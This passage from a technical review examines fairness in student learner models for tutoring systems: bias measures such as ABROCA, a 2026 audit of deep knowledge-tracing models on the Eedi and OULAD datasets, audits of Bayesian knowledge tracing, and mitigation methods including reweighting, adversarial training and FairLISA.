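One argument is that a developer who supplies knowledge as rules needs fewer student records. Rules may also steer a network away from coincidental patterns in the data, including ones that disadvantage a group. People can more easily challenge a model when its reasoning is visible, and teachers and other experts can take part in the design by writing rules. Rules could also express explicit fairness constraints, and in the Responsible-DKT paper Hooshyar and colleagues suggest adding rules for ethics and data protection.

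The reading example shows why this is plausible. A teacher who sees that the model assumes a slip rate of 0.1 could object that weaker readers will struggle to read the questions. Nobody could raise that objection by looking at the 200 unlabelled numbers inside DKT. But somebody still has to know about the reading problem already, because the displayed slip rate does not show that one group slips three times as often.

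### Which of these benefits have researchers tested?

Researchers have tested whether grounded models need less data, but they measured only how well the models predict. Responsible-DKT achieved a good AUC with a tenth of its training data. Hooshyar and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Tato and Nkambou, who combined a neural network with an expert-built Bayesian network and improved predictions from sparse data. One of that study's two tests used a logic tutor with 294 students.

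Using fewer records exposes fewer students, but it does not protect those whose records are still used, and a model trained on a handful of children may depend more heavily on each of them. Responsible-DKT predicted better from full records than from the first ten answers, which gives developers a reason to keep long histories. The paper did not test what the trained model reveals about any student.

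The claim about coincidental patterns rests largely on *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge* (2023), an earlier study from the same group. The researchers used data from 427 players of AutoThinking, a game in which the player programs a mouse to collect cheese and avoid cats, to predict whether a player's final score was high or low. In the training data, the amount of small cheese collected correlated with the score at 0.89. But players can collect plenty of it by trial and error, without using the loops and conditionals that the game is designed to help them practise. The researchers therefore built a neural network around rules that linked the score to programming concepts and skills, and compared it with ordinary networks.

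The ordinary network appeared to rely mainly on small cheese, while the rule-based one gave weight to concepts and skills. The rule-based network was 84.7% accurate and the ordinary one 83.5%. Those figures would be consistent with a test set of 85 players, in which case the rule-based network would have classified just one more player correctly.

The rule-based network also still used cheese. Two of its internal units, which the rules did not define, depended mostly on big cheese. Each had a weight of 2.4 in the final prediction, compared with 2.0 for skills and 0.8 for concepts.

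Some of the apparent contrast between the networks could also come from the different methods used to explain them. Hooshyar and colleagues explained the ordinary networks with LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simpler one, but extracted rules from the weights of the rule-based network. Their own paper lists LIME among the unreliable explanation methods, citing a study in which it and similar tools often credited less relevant inputs.

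The rules also don't establish causes. The researchers call the link between cheese and score spurious, but the game awards points for moving through non-empty tiles, so collecting cheese may well raise the score. Collecting cheese is, however, a poor sign of computational thinking, which the researchers wanted to measure. Their rules encode a belief about how skills lead to a score, and training then fits the weights to correlations in the data. Testing whether teaching loops improves performance would require teaching loops to some players and not to others.

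The fairness claim has the least support. The AutoThinking paper says its approach ensures "algorithmic fairness", but it doesn't compare players from its five countries or any other groups. In their study of Estonian pupils, Hooshyar and colleagues say that structured knowledge can compensate for "underrepresented groups". Their evidence is that the rule-based model found more of the low performers, who were a minority in the data. Finding them matters, but low performers are defined by the outcome itself, so a model could find more of them overall while missing more of the girls among them, or more of the children from poor families.

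*Towards responsible AI for education* blurs the same distinction when it discusses flawed data. Its main example is a 2024 study by Cui and others, who found that many questions in common knowledge-tracing datasets had received far more correct answers than incorrect ones, or the reverse. When they tested DKT, DKVMN and AKT on balanced data, performance dropped substantially, which suggests the models had partly learned whether students usually got each question right. This fault is serious, but correcting it would not show whether a model works equally well for different groups of students.

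The benefits of visible reasoning and expert involvement are still mostly argued rather than demonstrated. Reading rules directly from a model avoids the errors of an approximate explanation. But neither the AutoThinking study nor the Responsible-DKT study tested whether teachers who see the rules notice unfair treatment, or whether a model designed with teachers is fairer than one designed without them.

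### Should sound assessment come first?

In their study of language models as learner models, Hooshyar and colleagues argue that responsible tutoring first requires accurate, stable estimates of what a student knows. They consider a system without such estimates fundamentally less responsible, even if it is later used ethically. They therefore examined only assessment and did not study explainability, ethical decision-making, user trust or privacy.

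There is a good case for this order. A tutor that misjudges every student equally badly helps none of them, and a developer could close a gap between groups by making the estimates worse for the group the model serves better. If a system cannot teach, protecting the student records it collects is not enough to justify collecting them.

A responsible tutor needs sound assessment, but sound assessment is not sufficient. If weaker readers make up a tenth of the students in the slip-rate example, average estimated mastery across the whole class is 0.49 when the true value is 0.50, so an overall check would barely detect the problem. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) audited four deep knowledge tracing architectures and found that the most accurate one amplified demographic bias.

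Putting assessment first also creates practical problems if it means leaving the rest until later. By the time the estimates are good enough, the developer has already collected the students' data, and may not have recorded which students found the questions hard to read.

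## How is unfairness in a learner model measured, and how much has been found?

A fairness audit compares a model's predictions for one group of students, such as girls or poorer pupils, with its predictions for a reference group, usually the largest. Researchers use four main measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Four measures on a worked example

Suppose a model predicts whether 100 answers from better-off pupils and 100 from poorer pupils will be right. It gives each answer a probability of either 0.8 or 0.4, and these probabilities are accurate for both groups.

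| | Better-off pupils | Poorer pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given a probability of 0.8 | 50, of which 40 are right | 30, of which 24 are right |
| Answers given a probability of 0.4 | 50, of which 20 are right | 70, of which 28 are right |
| All right answers | 60 | 52 |

The auditor counts any probability above 0.5 as a predicted right answer. Ŷ = 1 means a predicted right answer, Y = 1 means an actual one, and A is the group, either b (reference) or c (comparison).

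Statistical parity compares how often the model predicts success in each group:

parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = c) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

In the example this is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. The measure doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. On Eedi, an online mathematics platform, pupils with a marker of poverty (eligibility for free school meals or the pupil premium, a grant for disadvantaged pupils) answered 52.9% of test questions correctly, and other pupils 60.0%. Even a perfect predictor would show a parity gap of 0.071 there, and a model could only reach zero by making mistakes. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) object in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* that if women drop out of an online course more often than men, a model that satisfies parity can't predict this, so the course team can't use it to direct help to women.

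Equalized odds takes the actual answers into account. It requires two gaps to be zero:

true-positive gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = c) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

false-positive gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = c) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The model correctly predicted 24 of the poorer pupils' 52 right answers and 40 of the other pupils' 60, a gap in rates of −0.21. It mistakenly predicted success for 6 of the poorer pupils' 48 wrong answers and 10 of the others' 40, a gap of −0.13. Auditors often report only the larger gap, without its sign. A perfect predictor would score zero, but this model would also score zero if the cut-off were 0.3, because it would then predict success for everyone. Gardner and colleagues show a model of course dropout that satisfies equalized odds at exactly four cut-offs and misses it by a wide margin at many others.

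The per-group AUC gap avoids choosing a cut-off:

AUC gap = AUC of group c − AUC of group b

Here it is 0.67 − 0.71 = −0.04. This measure can hide differences when the two groups' ROC curves cross, because an advantage at some cut-offs cancels a disadvantage at others. Gardner and colleagues therefore proposed ABROCA, the absolute area between the two curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_c(x) − ROC_b(x)| dx

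ROC(x) is a group's true-positive rate at the cut-off where its false-positive rate is x. In the example, the curves cross. The poorer pupils' curve is above the other on the left, where the area between them is 0.012, and below it on the right, where the area is 0.052. The AUC gap is the difference between these areas, 0.040, while ABROCA is their sum, 0.064.

ABROCA does not show which group the model serves worse. Like AUC, it measures only ranking, so it would stay at 0.064 if the developer halved every probability for the poorer pupils alone. To catch that fault, an auditor has to check calibration, which means checking whether answers given a 0.8 probability of being right are right 80% of the time in each group.

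The model in the example is perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet all four measures show a gap because more of the poorer pupils' answers fall into the 0.4 category. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar and colleagues note that when groups succeed at different rates, no model can be fair in every way. Developers have to choose equal predicted rates of mastery, equally correct predictions, or some compromise.

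### How chance inflates ABROCA

Two ROC curves drawn from a limited number of answers will differ a little even if the model is equally good for both groups. These random differences can raise or lower the AUC gap, so they average out over many samples, but each one adds to ABROCA, which counts the area between the curves as positive whichever curve is higher.

Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured the effect by simulating two equally large groups with the same true AUC of 0.8. The correct ABROCA was zero, but the median result was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, even the lower end of the 95% range was 0.03, so a researcher could be confident of a bias that did not exist. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, and worst when groups and outcomes were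 both that uneven. Education data are often like this, since minority groups may number in the hundreds and most answers on an easy skill are right.

A permutation test shows how large ABROCA would be by chance in a particular dataset. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, sets out the steps:

1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random, leaving the predictions and answers as they are, and calculate ABROCA again.
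3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Take the share of shuffled values that exceed the real one. This is the p-value, and a small one means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

The test limits false positives but often misses real bias. In Borchers's simulations with 1,000 test cases, it had the customary 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the true AUC gap was at least 0.1. Detecting a gap of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 cases, even with balanced groups. Many studies that report no significant bias may have had too little data to detect it.

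In tutoring data, one student may contribute more than a hundred answers, and those answers tend to resemble one another. Treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, the 2026 audit of deep models, therefore shuffled the labels of whole students. It also used a student-level bootstrap, which draws students at random with replacement, recalculates ABROCA for each new sample and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of results. This range indicates roughly how large a gap is but can't establish that one exists, because ABROCA is never negative and resampling adds noise that pushes it up. In one comparison, ABROCA was 0.004, below its bootstrap range of 0.005 to 0.016.

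### Four deep models on two datasets

For the audit, published in September 2026, researchers trained DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT models on two public datasets. Eedi supplied 15.9 million multiple-choice mathematics answers from 118,971 students. OULAD supplied 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. The researchers tested each model on the fifth of the students whose data they had kept out of training.

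| Model | Eedi: AUC | Eedi: ABROCA by poverty | Eedi: ABROCA by gender | OULAD: AUC | OULAD: ABROCA by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.840 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.841 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.839 | 0.015 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

On Eedi, every model predicted poorer pupils' answers less well. None of the 200 shuffles produced a poverty gap as large as the real one for any model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The AUC gaps, at 0.018 to 0.023, match the ABROCA values because the poorer pupils' curve lies below the other almost everywhere, so ABROCA adds nothing to the simpler measure here. The parity gaps are larger, at 0.110 to 0.116, but even a perfect predictor would show a gap of 0.071, and a cut-off can exaggerate a difference in success rates, as in the worked example. The comparison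 excludes the 71% of students who have no poverty record.

Gender made almost no difference on Eedi, and *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports a similar result. It withheld the least certain fifth or so of three models' predictions. The share withheld was 19–22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It varied more by age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

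On OULAD the pattern was reversed, with the models predicting women's results less well than men's. The gap was statistically significant for all four models, and remained so for three after correcting for the 44 tests the researchers ran. The researchers found no significant gap by neighbourhood deprivation, disability or earlier education. The disability result is weak evidence that no gap exists, because the test data included only 327 disabled students, with about seven results each.

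These findings depend on the score threshold for a "correct" answer. OULAD records scores, and the researchers set the threshold at 70 because 96% of results pass the official mark of 40. When they repeated the audit at 60, the gender gap was no longer significant for any model. At 40 it was significant again and about twice as large, at 0.032 to 0.039, and a deprivation gap of the same size appeared. These larger values may not mean greater unfairness, because ABROCA can be inflated when so few results are fails, and the p-values, at up to 0.045, were only just significant.

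### Is the most accurate model the most biased?

AKT had both the highest AUC on Eedi and the largest poverty gap. The difference in ABROCA between AKT and DKT is small (0.005) but well supported. When the researchers resampled the same students for both models, the difference stayed between 0.0025 and 0.0068, and retraining AKT from three random starting points changed its ABROCA by at most 0.0003.

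The other three models receive only the skill a question belongs to, whereas AKT also receives the question's identity and learns a difficulty value for each of Eedi's 27,613 questions. These values are called Rasch embeddings, after a standard model of test difficulty. When the researchers trained AKT without them (an ablation), AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and ABROCA from 0.023 to 0.018, so both the extra accuracy and the extra bias came from this component. Full AKT also predicted under-13s better than students aged 16 and over, by 1.7 points of AUC, and most of that gap disappeared without the embeddings. The paper suggests that the difficulty values may absorb differences in which questions each group encounters, but it did not test this.

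The OULAD results are consistent with this explanation. Each of the 188 assessments in OULAD counts as its own skill, so knowing the question adds no information beyond the skill. AKT was no more accurate than the other models on this dataset, and not clearly more biased.

In the paper, AKT's difficulty values raised overall AUC by about 4 points and widened the poverty gap by half a point. Unless the pupils with a poverty record differed greatly from the rest, predictions probably improved for poorer pupils too, though slightly less than for others. These figures suggest a milder effect than the paper's conclusion that disadvantaged pupils "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy. If predictions did improve for both groups, going back to a simpler model, which the paper lists among the realistic responses to a failed audit, would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for both.

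AKT's rank also depends on the measure. At a cut-off of 0.5, it had the smallest parity gap of the four models and the smallest equalized-odds gap (0.089, against 0.090 to 0.092 for the others), though such differences are too small to favour it. Higher accuracy does not always come with a larger gap. Gardner and colleagues compared five models that predict dropout across 44 online courses. The most accurate, a decision tree with an AUC of 0.715, had an average gender ABROCA of 0.028, while a neural network with an AUC of 0.653 had 0.035. The model with the lowest ABROCA, 0.018, had an AUC of only 0.558, so it was not much better than guessing for either gender.

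### Audits of Bayesian knowledge tracing

Earlier audits examined BKT. The most reassuring, *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024), studied 5,856 students in one American school district who used MATHia, a mathematics tutor that relies on BKT. AUC was 0.782 overall and differed by 0.017 between the best- and worst-predicted ethnic groups. For combinations of characteristics, such as Asian students who were not English learners, the largest gap was 0.033.

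Zambrano and colleagues saw no evidence of bias in a gap of 0.017, while gaps of 0.018 counted as significant in the 2026 audit. Sample size explains much of this difference in judgement. The best-predicted group in the MATHia study, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, had 14 members, so chance could easily have raised or lowered its score. The poverty comparison covers thousands of students. Its result differs from Eedi's because the model predicted economically disadvantaged students slightly better than others, at 0.783 against 0.779.

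This result may not carry over to other tutors. MATHia's developers have spent more than two decades adjusting its content to fit BKT, including rewriting questions that the model predicted badly, and all the students came from one school district. In *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Barrett, Day and Gal reached the opposite conclusion on public data, finding that BKT was biased with respect to income support and gender. They suspect the cause is the slip parameter, which ignores how quickly a student answers. Since the 2026 audit did not include BKT, these studies can't settle whether deep models are less fair than the older method.

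Stinar and colleagues also used MATHia data, but compared "emerging" readers with other students. In 2021–22, emerging readers got 68.7% of first answers right and the others got 77.6%. The model predicted 70.8% and 75.2% on average, so it overestimated emerging readers and underestimated the others. The two errors were about the same size, so the model looked equally accurate for both groups on average.

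The paper interprets its overall parity gap of −0.077 as a slight bias towards predicting lower knowledge for emerging readers. But a perfect predictor would have shown a gap of −0.089, so the model understated the difference between the groups. There are at least two possible reasons, with opposite consequences for teaching. Emerging readers may start with less mathematical knowledge than the model assumes, in which case it overestimates what they know. Or they may know as much as the model assumes but slip more often because the questions are hard to read, in which case it can underestimate what they know. This happens in the earlier slip-rate example, where the model predicts 55% right answers from weaker readers on the first exercise instead of 45%, then underestimates their knowledge.

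Part of the difference in success rates may also come from how the study defined its groups. A separate model estimated each student's reading ability from their first session in MATHia, using signs such as hints and correct first attempts, and the study classified the lowest quarter as emerging readers.

### Gaps on single skills

Stinar and colleagues, like the 2026 audit, found much larger gaps on particular skills than overall. A tutor decides about one skill at a time, so these gaps may matter more to a student than the overall gap does.

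In MATHia, 36 of the 50 skills examined showed a parity gap against emerging readers, including a gap of −0.262 on "apply exponent". Much of this could reflect real differences in success, but the paper doesn't give success rates for each skill. It also reports average odds, the mean of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, which was −0.181 for "apply exponent". That is more worrying but not conclusive, since the perfectly calibrated model in the worked example would score about −0.17. The fairest skill shown, "geometric transform", had a parity gap of only −0.009, but its AUC was 0.512, so the model treated both groups alike without usefully predicting their answers.

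The 2026 audit compared its skill-level results with chance, which matters because each skill has far fewer answers than the whole dataset. For AKT on Eedi, the median poverty ABROCA across 195 skills was 0.029. Shuffling the labels gave a median of 0.018, so chance alone would produce well over half of the typical gap. The worst skill reached 0.122, more than five times the figure for the whole dataset, and 39 skills remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The true number of significant skills is probably lower, because for this test the researchers shuffled individual answers instead of whole students. The 0.122 is probably also partly due to luck, since it is the highest of 195 results, and a second sample of pupils would show how much of it persists.

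### Does a gap of 0.02 matter?

An AUC gap of 0.02 means that if the model ranks 78 of 100 pairs of right and wrong answers correctly for one group, it ranks 76 correctly for the other. Other weaknesses in learner models are much larger. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, SAKT's AUC fell by about 0.17 over four years. Zhang, Guo and Li, in *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich*, grouped students by how much they had practised and found that DKT's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.64. Some of that spread is probably noise, since the whole dataset held only 10,877 attempts.

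The 2026 audit acknowledges that gaps of about 0.02 are small, but argues that they matter because they are systematic, fall on groups that are already disadvantaged, and did not shrink under two standard remedies. It does not claim that the gaps harm students, since showing that would require a study of the decisions a tutor makes. Borchers leaves teachers and policymakers to decide how large a gap must be before it is worth acting on, because the answer depends on what is at stake. A gap that gives a pupil one extra exercise is easier to accept than one that affects which course the pupil may take.

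On present evidence, an ABROCA of 0.02 is not a good reason to reject or approve a model. This value means that the model ranks one group's answers slightly less well, but it does not indicate whether the model's estimates for that group are too low or too high. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) showed that BKT can treat groups inequitably when its assumptions about learning are wrong. A school choosing a tutor would learn more from the model's calibration for each group on each skill, close to the mastery threshold, than from any of the four measures, provided there are enough answers to estimate it.

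## Which techniques reduce unfair predictions, and do they work?

A developer who finds a gap between groups can change the training data, the training process or how the tutor uses the model's predictions. Two standard techniques, reweighting and adversarial training, have barely changed the measured gaps in learner models. Studies of newer methods report better results, but mostly on other tasks and other measures of fairness.

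In *Path-Specific Causal Reasoning for Fairness-aware Cognitive Diagnosis*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that two neural diagnosis models could infer sensitive attributes, such as a student's country, from answers alone and used them to improve their predictions. Leaving these attributes out of the inputs therefore does not stop models from using them.

### Reweighting the training data

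Reweighting changes how much each answer counts in training. An answer from group g with result y (right or wrong) receives the weight:

w = P(g)P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g) is the share of all answers that come from the group, P(y) is the share with that result, and P(g, y) is the share with both. The weight is above 1 when the group and result occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated.

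The Eedi test data can illustrate the calculation, although the 2026 audit computed its weights from the training data. Among pupils with a poverty record, poorer pupils gave 21.6% of the answers, and 58.5% of all answers were right. If poverty and success were unrelated, right answers by poorer pupils would make up 12.6% of all answers. They actually make up 11.4%, so each of these right answers gets a weight of 12.6/11.4, or 1.11.

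| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer pupils | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Other pupils | 0.97 | 1.04 |

With these weights, both groups appear to succeed 58.5% of the time. But the poorer pupils' answers still make up 21.6% of the total weight, so training puts no more emphasis than before on predicting those answers well.

Stinar and colleagues tried reweighting on MATHia's Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) models, and it barely changed the parity gap between emerging readers and other readers. The gap went from −0.077 to −0.078 in one school year and stayed at −0.066 in the next. On "apply exponent", the skill with the largest gap, it went from −0.262 to −0.263. They suggest that reweighting balances a dataset as a whole and so misses problems in individual skills.

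Another explanation is that BKT uses the same parameters for all students. Reweighting the data can adjust these parameters slightly, but two students with the same answers still get the same prediction. If emerging readers slip more often because the questions are hard to read, reweighting can't give them a separate slip rate.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove information about the group from the model's internal summary of a student. The audit, *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, used a version called gradient reversal:

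1. The learner model processes a student's answers and forms its summary, from which it predicts the next answer.
2. A small second network, the adversary, receives the same summary and guesses the student's group.
3. Training adjusts the adversary so that it guesses better.
4. The adversary's error also produces a signal, the gradient, that shows how the summary would have to change to make the group easier to guess. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of this signal and multiplies it by a strength, λ, before passing it to the learner model.
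5. The learner model therefore changes its summary to make the group harder to guess, while the usual training signal still pushes it to predict answers well.

In effect, the learner model minimises:

answer loss − λ × adversary's loss

Using a summary that does not reveal pupils' group should help if the model predicts one group badly because it relies on stereotypes about that group. For example, if the summary does not reveal which pupils are poor, the model cannot use it to treat them differently.

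### What the 2026 audit found

The researchers applied both techniques to all four deep models, targeting unfairness related to poverty on Eedi and gender on OULAD. The table gives ABROCA for two of the models, with overall AUC in brackets.

| Dataset and model | Untreated | Reweighted | Adversarial, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, DKT | 0.018 (0.765) | 0.018 (0.764) | 0.018 (0.759) |
| Eedi, AKT | 0.023 (0.807) | 0.023 (0.806) | 0.023 (0.800) |
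| OULAD, DKT | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| OULAD, AKT | 0.019 (0.839) | 0.020 (0.838) | 0.004 (0.711) |

In 15 of the 16 treated runs, ABROCA changed by at most 0.0015. In the other, adversarial training of AKT on OULAD, ABROCA fell to 0.004, but AUC also fell from 0.839 to 0.711. That ABROCA improvement could be chance (p = 0.20), because a model that ranks answers so badly produces noisy ROC curves for both groups. On Eedi, adversarial training lowered every model's AUC by 0.004 to 0.007 and left the poverty gap unchanged, so it probably made predictions slightly worse for both groups.

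A faulty adversary could explain such a result, so the researchers checked it in two ways. An adversary that has learned nothing can still predict each group's share of the students, which gives a loss of 0.536 on Eedi. At λ = 1 the adversary always finished within 0.005 of this chance level, so it could not recognise the groups. At λ = 0.1, where training puts less pressure on the learner model to hide the group, the adversary did learn something about gender from DKT's summaries on OULAD, with a loss of 0.666 against a chance level of 0.692. With AKT it learned nothing even at λ = 0.1, so the check is weakest for the model with the largest poverty gap.

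The gap remained even though the adversary could detect almost no information about the group. The researchers suspect the cause is noisier answers or less data for some groups, which neither technique can fix. If poorer pupils guess more often, for instance, more of their right answers are due to luck, and removing information about poverty from the model does not make those answers easier to predict.

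The result has limits:

- The audit covers only two techniques.
- Each treated model on Eedi comes from a single training run. Retraining untreated models there moved ABROCA by at most 0.0006, so a large hidden effect is unlikely.
- On OULAD, retraining alone moved the gender gap by about 0.003, twice the largest change from treatment outside the collapsed run. A small real effect could be lost in that variation.
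- The researchers varied λ only on OULAD and tried only 0.1, 0.3 and 1. AKT was unharmed at 0.3 and collapsed at 1, and they tested nothing in between. Their conclusion that no usable setting exists goes further than three values allow.
- The results after treatment cover ABROCA and AUC only. Reweighting is meant to break the link between group and success, so it might have narrowed the parity gap without affecting either score, although it did not do so in MATHia.

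### Removing the group from a student's profile

Researchers in cognitive diagnosis report more success. Their methods alter the student's profile, which is the stored set of proficiency estimates. Most of these researchers test their methods on data from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds.

*Understanding and improving fairness in cognitive diagnosis* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents FairCD, which splits each student's proficiency into a "bias" part and a "fair" part. It trains the two parts on separate tasks so that the bias part captures the influence of the sensitive attribute and the fair part stays independent of it. FairCD then reports only the fair part as its diagnosis. According to the paper, this works on PISA data.

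FairLISA addresses a practical problem, which is that a school may know the sensitive attribute of only some students. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *FairLISA* (2023), place a small network called a filter between the original profile and the prediction. A discriminator, which plays the adversary's role, tries to guess the group from the filtered profile. Training alternates between the two networks, and the filter minimises:

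λ₁ × task loss + λ₂ × L_known + λ₃ × L_unknown

The task loss keeps the profile useful for predicting answers. L_known covers students whose group is on record, and it falls as the discriminator gives less probability to the correct group. L_unknown covers everyone else. Nobody can say whether the discriminator is right about them, so the filter tries to make it undecided. For one student and two groups, with D as the probability the discriminator gives to the first:

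L_unknown = D log D + (1 − D) log(1 − D)

This value is −0.33 when the discriminator assigns 90% probability to one group and −0.69 when it assigns 50% to each, so the filter lowers it by making the discriminator's predictions less certain. Unlike the earlier FairGNN, the method does not need to predict the missing labels.

To test the result, the researchers trained a new network, the attacker, to recover the group from the finished profiles. An attacker's AUC of 0.5 would mean that it could do no better than chance. For a diagnosis model based on item response theory, the results on PISA were:

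| | Untreated | FairLISA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's AUC, region | 0.586 | 0.541 |
| Attacker's AUC, parents' education | 0.593 | 0.549 |
| Attacker's AUC, family wealth | 0.557 | 0.528 |
| AUC for predicting answers | 0.748 | 0.747 |

This removed about half of the attacker's advantage over chance in predicting region and parents' education, with almost no loss of accuracy. A neural diagnosis model lost more accuracy, as its AUC for predicting answers fell from 0.811 to 0.804. Its fairness results are hard to interpret because the paper prints identical figures for it and another model, probably by mistake.

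The 2026 audit tested its summaries with the adversary from training. Training a new attacker is a stricter test, because an adversary that the learner model was trained to defeat may miss information that a new one could find. The summaries might therefore reveal more about the groups than the audit found.

### Is a profile unfair if it reveals the group?

The FairLISA and audit results do not contradict each other because they measure different things. A profile can hide a student's group while the model still ranks one group's answers less accurately.

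The attacker's score is also an imperfect measure of fairness because it can exceed 0.5 even when every estimate is correct. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another have mastered a skill, and a model identifies correctly who has mastered it. An attacker who guesses that students with the skill belong to the first group would reach an AUC of 0.55, and the only way to lower that to 0.5 is to make some of the estimates false. On the PISA data, the attacker scored between 0.55 and 0.6 on untreated profiles, so some of what FairLISA removed may have been real differences in what students knew. If so, a tutor using the filtered profiles could give students from poorer families less help than they need.

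*A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* reports a related objection, that sensitive attributes can carry useful information, so only the shortcuts based on them should be removed from a model. Path-specific causal methods are designed to separate the useful information from the shortcuts.

The FairLISA paper also compares the groups' average prediction errors on each exercise, which shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates one group's performance. These results are more reassuring, because every method tested, including older adversarial ones, narrowed the gap between groups. For a tutor, a smaller gap is more useful than a lower attacker's score, because it concerns whether the predictions are right.

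### Changing the assumptions about answers

If the unfairness comes from a wrong assumption in the model, a developer can correct the assumption. Barrett and colleagues found bias by income support and gender, and they propose reducing it with time-augmented BKT, which takes a student's answer speed into account. They report a significant gain in fairness with no loss of predictive performance.

As in the earlier reading example, a wrong answer lowers estimated mastery less when the slip rate is higher. If a model treated hasty mistakes as more likely to be slips, those mistakes would therefore lower a student's estimated mastery less. This adjustment does not use group labels, since the same rule applies to everyone who answers quickly.

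A model that treats slow mistakes as a lack of knowledge could underestimate weaker readers even more, because they may answer slowly while working through the text. The gain for income and gender therefore does not show that the method is fair to every group.

Stinar and colleagues propose a more direct way to account for reading. Developers could add a "reading" skill to the steps that need it, and the tutor would estimate it alongside the mathematical skills. A wrong answer to a wordy fractions question could then count partly against reading instead of wholly against fractions. They have not tested this, and someone would have to decide which steps depend on reading.

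### Separate thresholds for each group

After training, a developer can change how a tutor uses the model's predictions without changing the model. With group-specific thresholds, the tutor declares mastery at a different estimate for each group, usually to equalise an error rate across groups.

In the reading example, weaker readers slip more often than the model assumes, and practice ends when the estimate passes 0.95. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.8 for weaker readers, one right answer on the first exercise is enough to finish, because it takes the estimate to 0.84. Among weaker readers who already have the skill, 70% would finish within two exercises instead of 49%, much closer to the stronger readers' 81%. But 20% of those who start without the skill would also finish, instead of 5%.

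A developer who wants to be equally sure of everyone who passes would have to move the threshold the other way. After two right answers, the model estimates a 0.96 probability that a weaker reader has the skill, but the true probability is 0.94. The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether needless practice or missed practice does more harm.

The 2026 audit lists thresholds among the realistic responses to a failed audit but did not test them. Thresholds could not have changed its ABROCA results because they don't change how the model ranks answers, so an evaluation would have to count wrong mastery decisions instead. The audit also suggests that people review mastery decisions for the skills and groups where it found the largest gaps. This would need no retraining but would take up teachers' time.

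### Working without sensitive data

Most of these techniques require data on which group each student belongs to, and schools often lack it. On Eedi, where 71% of students have no poverty record, the poverty comparison could include only 6,787 of the 23,795 students in the test set.

| Technique | Group label needed in training? | Label needed for each student in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, adversarial training, FairCD | Yes | No |
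| FairLISA | For some students | No |
| FairWISA | No | No |
| Time-augmented BKT | No | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | To set the thresholds | Yes |

The FairLISA study hid between 20% and 95% of the group labels in its PISA data to test how well the methods coped. With 95% hidden, several older methods did no better than an untreated model, while FairLISA still made the group harder to guess and beat FairGNN by 8%. However, PISA includes 403,609 students, so even 5% of the labels covers well over 10,000 of them, far more than a single school district would have.

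FairLISA also assumes that the filtered profiles of students with and without labels have the same distribution. If schools that record poverty differ from schools that don't, the filter may work well in the schools that record it and badly in the others. According to the audit, the missing labels in its own data may follow such a pattern.

FairWISA needs no group labels in training. Hefei University of Technology's *Pioneering a New Paradigm of Educational Equity* (2025) describes how the method alternates between two steps. The "max" step sorts students into invented groups that make the current model look as unfair as possible. The "min" step retrains the model to reduce the unfairness between those groups. The idea is that a model that serves no group badly, however the students are divided, should also be fair to girls or to poorer pupils. The university reports that FairWISA was fairer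 and more accurate than existing methods on PISA data.

The invented groups may not match any real group. They could separate careless students from careful ones, and a developer without labels could not tell. The researchers evaluated the result using labels for gender, economic background and membership of the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs PISA. A school without such records could train the model but not check it this way.

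Some researchers group students by information that every tutor already has, such as how much a student has practised. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* presents a method that combines students' answer records with signals from their dialogue, and learns how much to rely on each as a student's history grows. This made accuracy more even across such groups. *Towards Accurate and Fair Cognitive Diagnosis via Monotonic Data Augmentation* (2024) also treats sparse records as a source of unfair diagnoses. Such work may indirectly help disadvantaged students, since poorer pupils in the Eedi test set had an average of 148 answers, compared with 180 for other pupils. But 148 answers is not a short history, so sparse data can explain at most part of the poverty gap.

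Researchers can also estimate which group each student belongs to, as Stinar and colleagues did with reading ability. Misclassifying students can hide a real gap or distort its size.

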